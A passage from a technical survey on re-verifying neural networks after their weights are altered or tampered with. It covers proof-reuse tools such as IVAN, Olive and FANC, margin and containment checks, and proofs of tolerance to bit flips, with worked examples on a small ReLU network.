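IVAN uses these scores in two ways. *Reordering* changes the heuristic that picks the next neuron to split. IVAN averages a neuron's improvement over all the places where the old search split on it, and mixes this average, H_obs, with the score H that the verifier's usual heuristic assigns:

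α·H + (1 − α)·(H_obs − θ).

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the usual heuristic counts. Neurons whose splits helped by more than the threshold θ move up the ranking, and the others move down. The usual heuristic estimates in advance how useful a split will be, while H_obs measures how useful it was, although on a slightly different network.

*Pruning* removes splits from the old tree if they improved the bound by no more than θ. Only one of a removed split's two subtrees can take its place. IVAN keeps the subtree below the child whose bound changed less, since that child's problem is closer to the parent's. The verifier then starts from the leaves of the pruned tree and uses the reordered heuristic for any further splits.

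The four-ReLU network from the first section shows the effect of each step. The researchers changed its weights slightly and counted the bounds and splits needed to prove the specification again.

| Method | Starting point | Bounds computed | New splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh search | root | 9 | 4 |
| Reuse only | the 5 old leaves | 5 | 0 |
| Reordering only | root, with the new order | 5 | 2 |
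| All of IVAN | the 3 leaves of the pruned tree | 3 | 0 |

In this example, the old search split first on the neuron that helped least. Reusing the tree keeps this split. Reordering avoids it but has to start again from the root. Pruning removes the split and one of its two subtrees, and bounds at the three remaining leaves are enough for the proof.

Discarding a whole subtree is safe, even though the old proof relied on it, because every remaining split keeps both its sides. The leaves therefore still cover all of X, as they do in DeepInc. Ugare and colleagues prove that IVAN is sound and complete.

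As with DeepInc, someone who can edit the stored tree could hide a counterexample only by deleting a leaf. A program can detect the deletion by checking that every split has both sides.

### How large a change the tree survives

Ugare and colleagues also calculate how far the weights can move before the old tree might stop working. Their theorem covers changes to the weights of the last layer only. Let E be the table of changes and ‖E‖ the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let m be the lowest margin that the verifier can guarantee with a given tree. Let C be the list of coefficients that turn the network's outputs into the margin, and η the greatest length (the square root of the sum of squares) that the list of values entering the last layer can have, according to the verifier's bounds. If

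‖E‖ ≤ |m| / (‖C‖·η),

then the tree proves the specification for the modified network exactly when it proves it for the original.

The last layer multiplies its incoming values by the weights, so the change shifts the outputs by at most ‖E‖·η and the margin by at most ‖C‖·‖E‖·η. If the margin shifts by no more than |m|, a positive margin cannot become negative.

For the small network's two-leaf tree, m is 0.5 and ‖C‖ is 1. Only one hidden neuron is active at a time and its value is at most 1, so η is 1. The theorem therefore allows the output weights a and b to change by up to 0.5 in total length, and no more generous limit would be correct, since raising a by 0.5 brings the output to 1.5. (The theorem lets the margin reach exactly zero, while the small network's specification requires outputs strictly below 1.5.)

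The theorem also applies to trees that fail to prove the specification. For the root alone, m is −0.5, and the interval bounds allow both hidden values to be 1 at once, so η is √2 and the limit is about 0.35. If the change is smaller than this limit, the root must stay undecided and the leaves must stay settled. A fresh search with the same splitting heuristic would then rebuild the old tree, so pure reuse achieves its full factor of 2 − 1/L, which is 1.5 here.

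In practice the theorem applies to few attacks, because a flipped bit can land in any layer and the theorem covers only one. The limit also shrinks as the last layer gets wider, because η can grow with the square root of the number of incoming values. Flipping the leading exponent bit of a floating-point weight can change the weight by thousands, far beyond any limit of this kind. IVAN remains correct beyond the limit, but the old tree is not guaranteed to help.

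### IVAN's measured speed

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on the ACAS Xu networks and on five image classifiers, two for handwritten digits and three for photographs of objects. They altered the networks by storing the weights as 16-bit or 8-bit integers, and in a separate stress test they shifted every weight at random. For the image classifiers, they checked local robustness and compared IVAN with a verifier that used the triangle relaxation and ReLU splitting but no stored tree. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was, with values below 1 meaning that it was slower.

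| Image classifier | Neurons | 16-bit | 8-bit | Random, 2% | Random, 5% | Random, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Objects, basic | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wide | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deep | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

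The researchers report a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 on image classifiers and 3.8 on ACAS Xu, where both verifiers split the input range instead of the ReLUs. By total time, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast on the 16-bit ACAS Xu networks and 3.1 times as fast on the 8-bit ones.

The gain from reusing the tree shrinks as the change to the network grows. It was smaller for 8-bit than for 16-bit weights on every network, and with random shifts of 10 per cent IVAN was slower than a fresh search on four of the five classifiers. On the convolutional digit classifier, even shifts of 5 per cent made it take almost twice as long. After changes this large, the old tree no longer resembles the one that the modified network needs, so the verifier starts with splits that do not help.

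On 100 robustness problems for the fully connected digit classifier with 16-bit weights, most of the time IVAN saved came from a few hard ones. In the best case, it took 1.73 seconds instead of 75.54, a 43-fold speedup, after pruning had cut a tree of 345 nodes down to one with 14 leaves. On 83 of the problems, IVAN gained less than 20 per cent or was slightly slower, because the trees were tiny and left almost nothing to reuse. Those 83 problems took IVAN about 16 seconds altogether, so the lack of speedup there hardly matters.

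The researchers also tested the techniques separately. Reordering alone beat reuse alone in nine of the ten combinations of image classifier and storage format. Knowing which neurons are worth splitting therefore seems more valuable to carry over from an old proof than the finished splits. The result depends on the threshold θ, though. On the fully connected digit classifier, reordering with θ = 0 gave no speed-up, while the full method was still about 2.5 times as fast. Reuse alone gave a speed-up of 2.51 on that network, above the theoretical maximum of 2. That maximum assumes that every bound takes the same time and that both searches end with the same tree, and neither has to be true of a quantised network.

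None of these changes was hostile, since nobody chose them to break a specification.

### When the modified network has a counterexample

The order in which a verifier checks the leaves matters mainly when the network is unsafe, because one counterexample ends the search. Suppose the old tree has 200 leaves and only one of them contains a counterexample. A verifier that checks the leaves in arbitrary order will compute about 100 bounds on average before it reaches that leaf, but it would compute only one if it started with the right leaf.

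A tamper check exists to find unsafe networks, so speed matters most when the network is unsafe. If the altered network keeps running during the check, time spent on leaves that contain no violation prolongs the exposure. A timeout is also worse for an unsafe network than for a safe one, because the danger goes undetected. If the operator takes the network out of service until the check finishes, speed on safe networks matters too, because it determines how long an unnecessary interruption lasts.

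IVAN's detailed results give no evidence that reusing the tree helps to find counterexamples. On 768 problems across five image classifiers and two storage formats, IVAN solved 13 that the ordinary verifier had not finished in time, and all 13 were proofs of safety. Both tools found 168 counterexamples, though this may only mean that the ordinary verifier had already found all that existed.

Olive, the 2025 tool by Zhang and colleagues, addresses this by using two quantities already in the old tree to rank which leaves to try first. One is the leaf's depth, the number of splits above it. Every split replaces an approximated ReLU with an exact one, so a candidate counterexample found deep in the tree is more likely to be real. The other is the margin the verifier guaranteed at the leaf for the original network. A leaf with a small margin was close to violating the specification, so a slight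 change in the weights may cause a violation.

The two quantities often conflict, because the guaranteed margin tends to grow with depth. Olive therefore has two variants. The *greedy* variant always takes the deepest leaf and uses the margin only to break ties. If it finds neither a proof nor a counterexample there, it splits the leaf and continues with the new, deeper nodes until it has finished that part of the tree.

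Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and four ReLUs. The old tree has four leaves, all at the same depth, with margins of 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Greedy Olive starts with the 0.5 leaf of the modified network and finds a counterexample at once. IVAN finds it after computing three bounds, and a fresh search finds it after six.

The ranking can also mislead. In a second modified version of the same network, the 0.5 leaf looks suspicious but contains no counterexample, so the greedy variant splits it before trying the leaf next to it and needs six bounds in all. The ranking would not help in the small network g either, since the two leaves have the same depth and the same margin of 0.5. With a = 1.6, the chance of starting with the right leaf is one half.

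The *balanced* variant tries to avoid getting stuck. It treats the choice of leaf as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play while still learning how well each one pays. Olive gives every undecided node a reward,

σ·(depth/K) + (1 − σ)·(p/p_min),

where K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p is the node's guaranteed margin (a negative number, since the node is undecided), p_min is the lowest margin in the old tree, and σ sets the balance between the two terms. A node with a real counterexample gets an infinite reward, which ends the search, and a settled node gets minus infinity, so that Olive never returns to it. A leaf's reward is the highest reward of any node below it.

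Among the leaves it has already tried, Olive picks the one with the highest value of

reward + c·√(2·ln N / n),

where n is the number of nodes it has examined at or below that leaf, N is the total for all the leaves tried so far, and c is a constant. The square root is large for leaves that Olive has barely looked at, so a neglected leaf eventually gets its turn even if its reward is modest. Olive adds new leaves from the old tree a few at a time, beginning with those that the greedy ranking favours. On the second modified network in the example, the balanced variant moves to the neighbouring leaf after one look at the misleading one, and finds the counterexample with four bounds instead of six.

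The reward formula divides a node's depth by K, the number of ReLUs, so its first term is tiny in a large network. At a depth of 10 in a network with 6,756 ReLUs, depth/K is about 0.0015. Unless σ is very close to 1, the balanced variant therefore ranks nodes almost entirely by margin, whereas the greedy variant ranks them by depth first.

Both variants are sound and complete because, like IVAN, they examine every leaf before declaring a network safe. For a safe network, Olive must settle the same leaves as any other method that starts from the old tree, so the ranking should make little difference.

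### Olive's experiments

Zhang and colleagues made 15 modified networks from five image classifiers with 512 to 6,756 neurons. They pruned each classifier to two or three degrees, setting between 0.1 and 12 per cent of the weights to zero, and stored the two classifiers for digits as 8-bit integers. Combining the networks with local robustness specifications gave 1,445 problems, on which they compared Olive with IVAN, Marabou, α,β-CROWN and a plain branch-and-bound search.

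They report significant gains over the existing tools as a whole, but Olive's advantage over IVAN was confined to problems where the modified network violates its specification. This is what one would expect if the ranking works, because a good order can shorten only a search that ends early.

The choice of problems favours tree reuse. For each image, the researchers searched for a robustness radius at which verifying the original network produced a fairly large tree, because a one-node tree contains nothing to reuse. Most of the trees had between 100 and 500 nodes. But in the IVAN experiments with the fully connected digit classifier, 86 of the 98 problems solved had trees of at most five nodes. An operator with a similar mix of problems would benefit from Olive on the hard ones and see little difference on the rest.

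Olive's modified networks also came from pruning and quantisation, so the experiments do not show how well the ranking works against an attacker who chooses the changes. It could plausibly work well or badly. By the same arithmetic as in IVAN's theorem, a small change to the last layer can break only leaves with small margins. An attacker limited to small changes would therefore tend to break the leaves that Olive would examine early if it ranked by margin alone.

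An attacker who can rewrite the file faces no such restriction. If they know the old tree, they could place the counterexample in a shallow leaf with a large margin, which the greedy variant would search last. The old margins can then be a poor guide. In the example from the second section, the right leaf had a margin of 0.5, but the extra neuron in the small network g raised the output there to 3. An operator who expects an informed attacker might do better to shuffle the leaves, or to run a ranked and a shuffled search in parallel and stop as soon as either finds a counterexample.

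### Conflicts are facts about one set of weights

IVAN and Olive reuse earlier decisions about how to divide the problem but recompute every bound. The method of Elsaleh and colleagues, described in the previous section, instead reuses learned conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that the solver has already shown to contain no counterexample.

The researchers added conflict reuse to Marabou and combined it with a separate solver for true-or-false problems. When the usual bounds don't settle a node of the search, Marabou passes the ReLU states fixed so far and all the stored conflicts to that solver. If the states contain a stored conflict, Marabou drops the case without further arithmetic. The solver can also deduce new states. For example, if a stored conflict rules out "neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive" and the search has fixed neuron 1 as active, then neuron 2 must also be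 active, and Marabou can treat neuron 2's ReLU as exact without splitting on it.

A few such deductions can save a lot of work. When the researchers looked for the largest radius at which a digit classifier stays robust, they recorded about 107 conflicts per image, which led to only eight dropped cases or deduced states. The solver still finished 185 of the 1,000 images within the time limit, compared with 160 for the ordinary version. It also finished all 491 spacecraft-docking problems, while the ordinary version finished 489.

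The benefit depends on how hard the problems are. In a third test, the researchers looked for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine a traffic-sign classifier's answer. Of 1,000 images, 930 produced no conflicts that later problems could reuse. For the other 70, the final sets averaged about 844 pixels with reuse and 849 without it, but the solver reached small sets sooner with reuse.

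None of these tests involved tampering, because the network stayed the same in all of them. When the weights change, reusing the old search tree only makes a verifier slower. Old conflicts, however, can be false, as in the small network with a = 1.6 from the previous section, and reusing them can make the verifier unsound.

Some changes do leave conflicts true. If a falls from 1 to 0.8, every output of the small network stays the same or gets smaller, so anything that kept the output below 1.5 still does. But an operator would first have to prove that the change doesn't raise the output for any input in question, and an attacker who wants to break an upper limit will raise the outputs.

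The general remedy is to prove each old conflict again with the new weights. A conflict recorded at a leaf lists the splits on the path from the root to that leaf, so proving it again means computing a new bound for the same case. IVAN does this when it starts from the old leaves. Leaf reuse can be understood as conflict reuse with this check added, and the check takes most of the computation.

Learned conflicts could still be useful after tampering, once the operator has the altered network and wants to know for which inputs it is safe. Suppose an aircraft flew with altered weights and a first check found a counterexample in one corner of X. Investigators would then run the verifier on a series of smaller input ranges to find the flight situations in which the network was still safe. Every conflict learned in the first check remains valid in these later checks, because they use the same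 altered network and each range lies within X.

### Related ways of reusing a proof

Elsaleh and colleagues mention two other methods for when the network itself changes. I-IVAN, which Tang published in 2024, also reuses successful splits from one network on another of related design. *Residual reasoning*, which Elboher, Cohen and Katz introduced in 2022, uses information from verifying a simplified network to speed up the verification of a more detailed one. The verifier produces each more detailed network by refining the previous one, so the relationship between them is known, but a tampered network's relationship to the original is not.

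Splitting the input range has an advantage over ReLU splitting when an attacker may have changed more than the weights. With input splitting, each leaf is a box of inputs, such as all x between 0 and 1, and its definition doesn't involve any neurons. The boxes cover X regardless of the network, so the old tree remains usable even if someone has added or removed neurons. In the small network with the inserted neuron, the interval bound for the box from 0 to 1 is 3, and running the network on x = 1 confirms it. Ugare and colleagues defined their problem for networks with identical layouts and tested only those, so their ACAS Xu results do not show how much time an old set of boxes would save on a rewired network.

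## Quick sufficient checks, and changes of structure

DeepInc, IVAN and Olive all work through the cases of an old search. An operator can sometimes avoid this with a short calculation that proves the modified network still meets its specification. If this check fails, the network may be safe or unsafe, and the operator has to run a slower method to find out.

### The margin test

The original small network never outputs more than 1, so it stays 0.5 below the limit of 1.5. A modification that raises the output by less than 0.5 at every input in X cannot break the specification. In general, if the original proof guarantees a margin m below an upper limit, the test is whether

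f′(x) − f(x) < m for every x in X.

The table applies it to five modifications of the small network, using interval bounds for the rise in output.

| Change | Bound on the rise | Margin test | True largest output | Specification met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2 | 0.2 | passes | 1.2 | yes |
| a = −1 | 0 | passes | 1 | yes |
| a = b = 1.4 | 0.8 | inconclusive | 1.4 | yes |
| a = b = 0.4, output bias 0.6 | 0.6 | inconclusive | 1 | yes |
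| a = 1.6 | 0.6 | inconclusive | 1.6 | no |

With a = b = 1.4, the output rises by 0.4·ReLU(x) + 0.4·ReLU(−x). Interval bounds allow both ReLUs to return 1 at once, which gives an upper bound of 0.8, but the true rise is 0.4·|x|, which is at most 0.4. Splitting X at x = 0 would tighten the bound enough for the test to pass. But after that split, the verifier could instead bound the modified network directly on the same two halves.

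A tighter bound does not help in the fourth row. The new output is 0.6 + 0.4·|x|, so the rise actually reaches 0.6 at x = 0, where the original output is 0 and the margin is large. The test fails because it compares the largest rise anywhere in X with the smallest margin anywhere in X.

On larger networks, most of the effort goes into bounding the rise tightly, which is the purpose of differential verification. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) built an early tool for this, *ReluDiff*. They rounded the weights of a network with four hidden neurons and bounded the change in its output. Bounding the original and rounded networks separately gave a range from −25.76 to 22.93, while tracking the difference from layer to layer gave −0.53 to 6.81 on the first pass. They also used several tools to compare a network with itself. ReluDiff proved in less than a second that the difference was negligible,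 whereas ReluVal, which analyses one network at a time, timed out after several hours. Of 842 comparison problems, ReluDiff proved 745 and no other tool proved more than 413.

An operator can further reduce the computation the test needs by calculating beforehand how far the weights may move. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, propose this method, which they call *perturbation tolerance*, for networks that keep learning while in use. If each layer's weights have moved by less than a precomputed amount, the earlier verification result still holds and the verifier does not need to bound any outputs.

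### Containment in a stored set

Many proofs store a set of possible values for each layer. In the small network, let p and q be the outputs of the two hidden neurons. The triangle relaxation proves that they lie in the set where p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p + q ≤ 1, and every point in this set gives an output of at most 1. If someone lowers the first hidden neuron's weight from 1 to 0.9, p is at most 0.9, and p and q still lie in the stored set. The output layer has not changed, so the rest of the old proof applies without recalculation.

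Raising the weight to 1.3 instead lets p reach 1.3, which is outside the stored set, although the specification still holds. A larger stored set could have included the new values, because the output layer gives an allowed output whenever p + q is below 1.5, and the new values meet that condition.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, extend this check to networks in which every layer may have changed. They call the stored sets *state abstractions*. Write S₁, …, S_n for these sets and g′₁, …, g′_n for the layers of the modified network. The old verdict stands if

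- g′₁ maps every input in X into S₁,
- each later layer g′_(i+1), except the last, maps every point of S_i into S_(i+1), and
- the last layer g′_n maps every point of S_(n−1) into P.

Each condition involves only one layer, so separate processors can check the conditions in parallel. The verifier can also skip some of the sets; with six layers, it could use only S₂ and S₄ and check three blocks of two layers each. Larger blocks are harder to analyse but more likely to pass, because the real values usually spread less than the stored sets allow.

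If one layer's values fall outside their old set, the verifier can enlarge that set and propagate it through the later layers. Once the result fits inside a later layer's old set, the rest of the old proof still applies. If it never fits, the verifier has to check whether the network can produce the extra values, which in the worst case means verifying the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network takes a camera image and outputs the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times and checked each new version against the stored sets. Three of the checks took between 4 and 9 per cent of the original verification time. The other took 38 per cent, which Cheng and Yan attribute to the short verification time of the first network. These percentages count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the total computation was larger.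 All four networks kept the property, so the experiment does not show how the method behaves on a network that violates it. Cheng and Yan also held the convolutional layers fixed and checked only the layers after them, so the check would not examine a convolutional weight that an attacker had altered.

### Templates that serve many specifications

A stored set saves more time if it serves many specifications. For example, a guarantee against small stickers on an image needs a separate specification for every position of the sticker. A sticker of 2 by 2 pixels requires 729 specifications for a single handwritten digit. In *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022) share stored sets across specifications in the tool FANC.

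FANC takes one region of the image, finds a large change to its pixels that the verifier can still prove safe, and follows the resulting values to an intermediate layer of the original network. It stores the box containing these values as a *template*. For a modified network, FANC widens the template to include the values this network computes for the unaltered image. It then runs the verifier on the modified network's later layers, starting from the template, and discards the template if the verifier fails to prove the specification.

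For each of the 729 specifications, the verifier then bounds the modified network only up to the template's layer. If the bounds lie inside a valid template, the specification holds. Otherwise, the verifier continues to the output as usual. FANC therefore stays sound however much the weights have changed, and it proves everything that the underlying verifier would, though that verifier is incomplete.

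Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four image classifiers with 1,400 to 8,960 neurons. On quantised versions, it was up to 4.1 times as fast as the underlying verifier, with a median of 1.55. On pruned versions, the maximum was 2.8 and the median 1.48. For one digit classifier, the speed-up was about 2.8 with 60 per cent of the weights removed and 1.09 with 70 per cent removed. With 80 per cent removed, FANC was slightly slower than a fresh run. These figures exclude the time needed to make the templates. With that time and the verification of the original network included, the speed-up for a single quantised version ranged from 0.99 to 2.35.

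Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, worked out when templates save time. Suppose a network has L layers, each taking the verifier a time ν, and that m templates at layer k serve r specifications. Let ρ be the share of specifications that a template settles, λ the cost of making one template, measured in full verifications, and η the time for comparing one specification with one template. Templates save time if

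ρ·(L − k)/L > λ·m/r + η·m/(L·ν).

The left side is the share of the work that the verifier skips, and the right side is the overhead. FANC usually needs 5 to 10 attempts to make a template, so it needs many specifications to make up for this overhead. It gives no overall gain for ordinary local robustness, where all pixels vary at once and each image has only one specification.

A template also has to be wide enough to contain many cases but tight enough to prove the specification, and sometimes no template is both. In the small network, interval bounds prove the specification for x ≥ 0 and for x ≤ 0 separately. But each half leaves a different neuron inactive, so a single box containing the hidden values from both halves must allow both p and q to reach 1. This gives an output bound of 2, which is too loose to prove the specification. Das and colleagues measure the share of neurons that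 keep the same state across all the cases, and find that templates are unlikely to help when this share is low. Their tool, FastCert, tries a small sample of specifications before deciding where to put templates, or whether to use any. On a large set of robustness problems with unmodified networks, it was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier template method.

### Writing two structures as one

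All these methods match each neuron of the modified network with one in the original. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes incremental verification in general as reusing results from an "architecture-same and parameter-similar" network. An attacker who edits the file can add or remove neurons, but an operator can often restore the match by adding neurons with zero weights.

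A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output. An operator can therefore represent a removed neuron by leaving it in the modified network and setting its outgoing weights to zero. For an added neuron, the operator writes the same neuron into the original, again with outgoing weights of zero. The neuron from the second section that raised the small network's output to 3 gives this pair:

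original: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 0·ReLU(x − 0.9)
modified: ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.9)

Both networks now have three hidden neurons and differ in one weight. The output rises by 20·ReLU(x − 0.9), which reaches 2 on X, so the margin test is inconclusive. The operator can then reuse the old search tree. IVAN requires both networks to have the same ReLUs, as the padded pair does. The old tree is also valid for the padded original, since the extra neuron does not change its outputs. Starting from the leaf x ≥ 0, IVAN finds the counterexample at x = 1.

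Zero weights can also represent some larger structural changes. If the attacker has inserted a layer, the operator can insert a layer into the original that passes every value on unchanged. One ReLU per value is enough, because the values come from earlier ReLUs and so are never negative, and ReLU(v) = v when v ≥ 0. The same method can carry a value through several layers to represent an added skip connection.

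Padding makes the verification problem larger. The old tree contains no splits on the added neurons, and each uncertain one can at worst double the number of cases. The operator also has to work out which neurons in the two networks correspond. If the attacker has shuffled them and the operator cannot recover the order, the operator can place both sets of neurons side by side and give each network zero weights on the other's set. This roughly doubles the width of every hidden layer, and the paired weights no longer resemble each other, so an incremental method can reuse little.

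Some changes cannot be written as a change of weights in a ReLU network. A few operations other than ReLU can be translated exactly. For example, the larger of u and v is v + ReLU(u − v). A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no exact translation into finitely many ReLUs because it is curved. Recurrent networks, which contain loops, also need other methods unless the operator can unroll the loop into a fixed number of steps. *DiffRNN* (2020) presents a way to bound the difference between two recurrent networks. For a smooth function σ, the difference σ(x + δ) − σ(x) depends on both the original value x and the shift δ, and earlier tools could not compute tight linear bounds for it. If no translation exists, the operator has to verify the modified network from scratch with a tool that supports its operations.

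### Merged neurons and residual reasoning

Some verifiers make a network easier to analyse by merging neurons into a much smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network stays below an upper limit, so does the original. If the verifier finds an input on which the smaller network exceeds the limit but the original does not, it splits a merged neuron back into its parts and repeats the check.

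In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) carry information from each attempt to the next. Suppose raising the value of either neuron v₁ or v₂ raises the output, and the verifier merged the two into v. For each incoming connection, v has the larger of the two neurons' weights. Its inputs come from earlier ReLUs, so they are never negative. Therefore, v must be active whenever v₁ and v₂ are both active.

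Suppose the search of the smaller network found no counterexample with v active. After v is split into v₁ and v₂, any counterexample with both active would also be a counterexample for the smaller network, because its output is at least as high. The verifier can therefore skip every case in which both are active, but only after checking that the two searches made matching splits elsewhere and that the neurons in later layers are fixed in states that preserve the comparison.

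Elboher and colleagues tested the method on 1,080 problems from ACAS Xu, with a two-hour limit for each. It timed out on 102, compared with 125 for the same merging method without reuse. It was faster on 188 problems and slower on 119. On average it visited 21.5 per cent fewer states of the search tree, but the bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time.

Before using residual reasoning on a tampered network, the operator would have to prove that the tampered network's output never exceeds the smaller network's. Cheng and Yan give a condition for this, which they call reusing a *network abstraction*. If the smaller network from the old proof also covers the modified network's outputs, the old verdict still holds. This condition is sometimes easy to check. Suppose v₁ and v₂ have weights of 3 and 1 on the same connection, so v has 3. If someone raises the 1 to 2 and changes nothing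 else, the larger weight is still 3, and the smaller network still gives a valid upper bound. If they raise it to 4, the old abstraction may no longer cover the network.

### A neuron that switches on outside X

Suppose an attacker adds a different neuron to the small network, so that it computes

|x| + 100·ReLU(x − 2).

For every x between −1 and 1, the new neuron's input lies between −3 and −1, so the neuron is inactive. The rise in output is 0, so the margin test passes. The containment check also passes, because p and q have not changed and the third hidden value is always 0. A full search would also return UNSAT, and even a test of exact equivalence on X would find no difference. All these results are correct, since the modified network meets its specification. At x = 3, however, it outputs 103 instead of 3. An integrity check would detect that the file had changed, but no analysis restricted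 to X can show what the change does at x = 3.

A specification over a wider range, with X running from −3 to 3, would catch the tampering. The limit must also rise because the original network reaches 3, so suppose outputs must stay below 3.5. On the half from 0 to 3, interval bounds give an upper bound of 3 + 100 = 103 for the modified network, and x = 3 is a counterexample. An attacker who knows the new range could instead use 100·ReLU(x − 4), which is zero until x exceeds 4, outside that range.

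Extending the original network's proof to a wider X can take little computation. Cheng and Yan use a *Lipschitz constant*, a number ℓ such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than ℓ·d. For the original small network, ℓ is 1. Every point in the wider range is within 2 of the old range, where the output is at most 1, so the output is at most 1 + 1·2 = 3 and the new specification holds. This argument applies only if the network is unchanged. The attacker's neuron raises ℓ to 101, and an operator who reused the old value of 1 would wrongly conclude that the modified network is safe.

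Stored sets can help with a wider X too, if the verifier is precise enough. In an example by Cheng and Yan, the old proof holds as long as a neuron in the second layer stays at or below 12. When the upper limits of two inputs rise from 1 to 1.1, interval analysis gives the neuron an upper bound of 12.4, which is too high. Exact analysis of the first two layers shows that the neuron never exceeds 6.2, so the rest of the proof still applies. On the model car, checks of this kind took 0.16 to 5.27 per cent of the original verification time.

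Larger extensions are harder to check because they leave more ReLUs uncertain. Somebody also has to decide what the network should do on the added inputs. For photographs, that would mean describing every possible image. Wei and Liu consider it impossible to verify an image detector on all potential images in advance. They propose checking a small range around each input as it arrives, before anything acts on the output. For the small network, a check around x = 3 would expose the added neuron the first time such an input occurred. This requires the verifier to keep up with the machine as it runs. Wei and Liu report that reusing results from one moment to the next made their checks up to 100 times as fast.

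A simpler safeguard is to reject inputs outside X before they reach the network. The added neuron then never switches on, provided the attacker cannot alter the software that rejects these inputs.

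## Proving in advance that no small change of weights can break the specification

Every check described so far needs the modified network, which an operator may never obtain. For example, bits flipped in memory disappear when the machine reloads the file, but the network may already have run with them. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the network has *tamper tolerance*, meaning that it would still meet its specification after any change within a stated limit, the *attack budget*.

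Write f_ρ for the network that results from applying a change ρ to the original network f. A recheck examines one known network f′ and has to show that

f′(x) lies in P for every x in X.

A tolerance proof has to show that

f_ρ(x) lies in P for every ρ within the budget and every x in X.

The claim that no small change of weights can break the specification covers a whole family of networks, so it is harder to prove than a claim about one network, and it is often false. If it holds, the specification remains true even when the operator does not notice the tampering. The guarantee applies only to the size of change it was proved for, so a proof against single bit flips does not protect against someone who can replace the whole file.

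### Every single flip in the small network

The small network in the second section stores a = 1 in four bits with a step of 0.25. Of the four possible single-bit flips, only the one that changes a to 1.5 breaks the specification, because outputs must stay strictly below 1.5. That one failure means the network does not tolerate single-bit flips.

The network has six other parameters: the output weight b, the two hidden weights and three biases. If they use the same format, the whole network has 28 possible single-bit flips.

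| Parameter | Stored pattern | Values after one flip | Values that break the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight a = 1 | 0100 | 1.25, 1.5, 0, −1 | 1.5 |
| Output weight b = 1 | 0100 | 1.25, 1.5, 0, −1 | 1.5 |
| First hidden weight, 1 | 0100 | 1.25, 1.5, 0, −1 | 1.5, −1 |
| Second hidden weight, −1 | 1100 | −0.75, −0.5, −2, 1 | −2, 1 |
| Each of three biases, 0 | 0000 | 0.25, 0.5, 1, −2 | 0.5, 1 |

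Twelve of the 28 flips break the specification. Flipping the sign bit of a is harmless, but flipping the sign bit of the first hidden weight turns ReLU(x) into ReLU(−x). Both hidden neurons then respond to negative inputs, and the output at x = −1 is 2, which exceeds the limit of 1.5. No single flip pushes the output above 2, so none of the 28 would break the specification if the limit were 2.5.

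### Why enumeration fails

Trying every flip works for seven parameters. In the paper on bit flips that the second section drew on, Zhang and colleagues (not the group behind Olive) define a budget by two numbers: the attacker may alter m parameters and flip up to n bits in each. If the network has K parameters of Q bits each, the number of possible attacked networks is

C(K, m) · [C(Q, 1) + C(Q, 2) + … + C(Q, n)]^m,

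where C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of K. For the small network with m = n = 1, this gives 7 × 4 = 28.

An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 weights and biases. If each is stored in 8 bits, checking every possible attack separately would mean verifying 106,440 networks for a single bit flip, about 2.2 million for up to four flips in one parameter, and more than 5.6 billion for one flip in each of two parameters.

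BFAVerifier, Zhang and colleagues' tool, assumes their default of one altered parameter, which may be any weight or bias. It treats all the values that a bit flip could give this parameter as a single interval. One calculation then covers every flip in that parameter, so a network with K parameters needs roughly K calculations. A slower, exact step checks any parameters that this fast step cannot prove safe.

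### Bounds for a weight that is not fixed

The fast step extends DeepPoly, the bounding method that DeepInc also uses. DeepPoly treats weights as known constants, but Zhang and colleagues' version, *SymPoly*, lets a weight w take any value between w_l and w_u. SymPoly therefore has to bound the product w·ReLU(z), in which both factors vary.

DeepPoly supplies two straight lines for the ReLU, a lower line L(z) and an upper line U(z), with ReLU(z) between them. For an uncertain ReLU, U is the upper edge of the triangle from the first section. L is either 0 or z, whichever encloses the smaller area. SymPoly scales these lines according to the sign of the weight:

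| Range of the weight | Lower bound on w·ReLU(z) | Upper bound on w·ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| w_l ≥ 0 | w_l·L(z) | w_u·U(z) |
| w_u ≤ 0 | w_l·U(z) | w_u·L(z) |
| w_l < 0 < w_u | w_l·U(z) | w_u·U(z) |

A cruder method would first replace the ReLU with the region between its two lines and then multiply that region by every possible weight. Suppose z lies between −1 and 2 and w between 1 and 3. The lower line is then L(z) = z, which gives −1 at z = −1, although the ReLU returns 0 there. Multiplying by every possible weight lowers the bound at that point to −3. SymPoly multiplies only by w_l = 1, so its lower bound there is −1.

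Biases are simpler to handle than weights, because an uncertain bias shifts the neuron's lower and upper linear bounds by the corresponding ends of its interval. Weights on the network's inputs need separate formulas because inputs, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative.

An interval also contains values that no flip can produce, which makes the bounds looser than necessary. BFAVerifier therefore starts with two intervals, one for the non-negative values and one for the negative values. If the bounds for an interval are inconclusive, it splits the interval at the midpoint, shrinks each half to fit the values that flips can produce, and recomputes the bounds.

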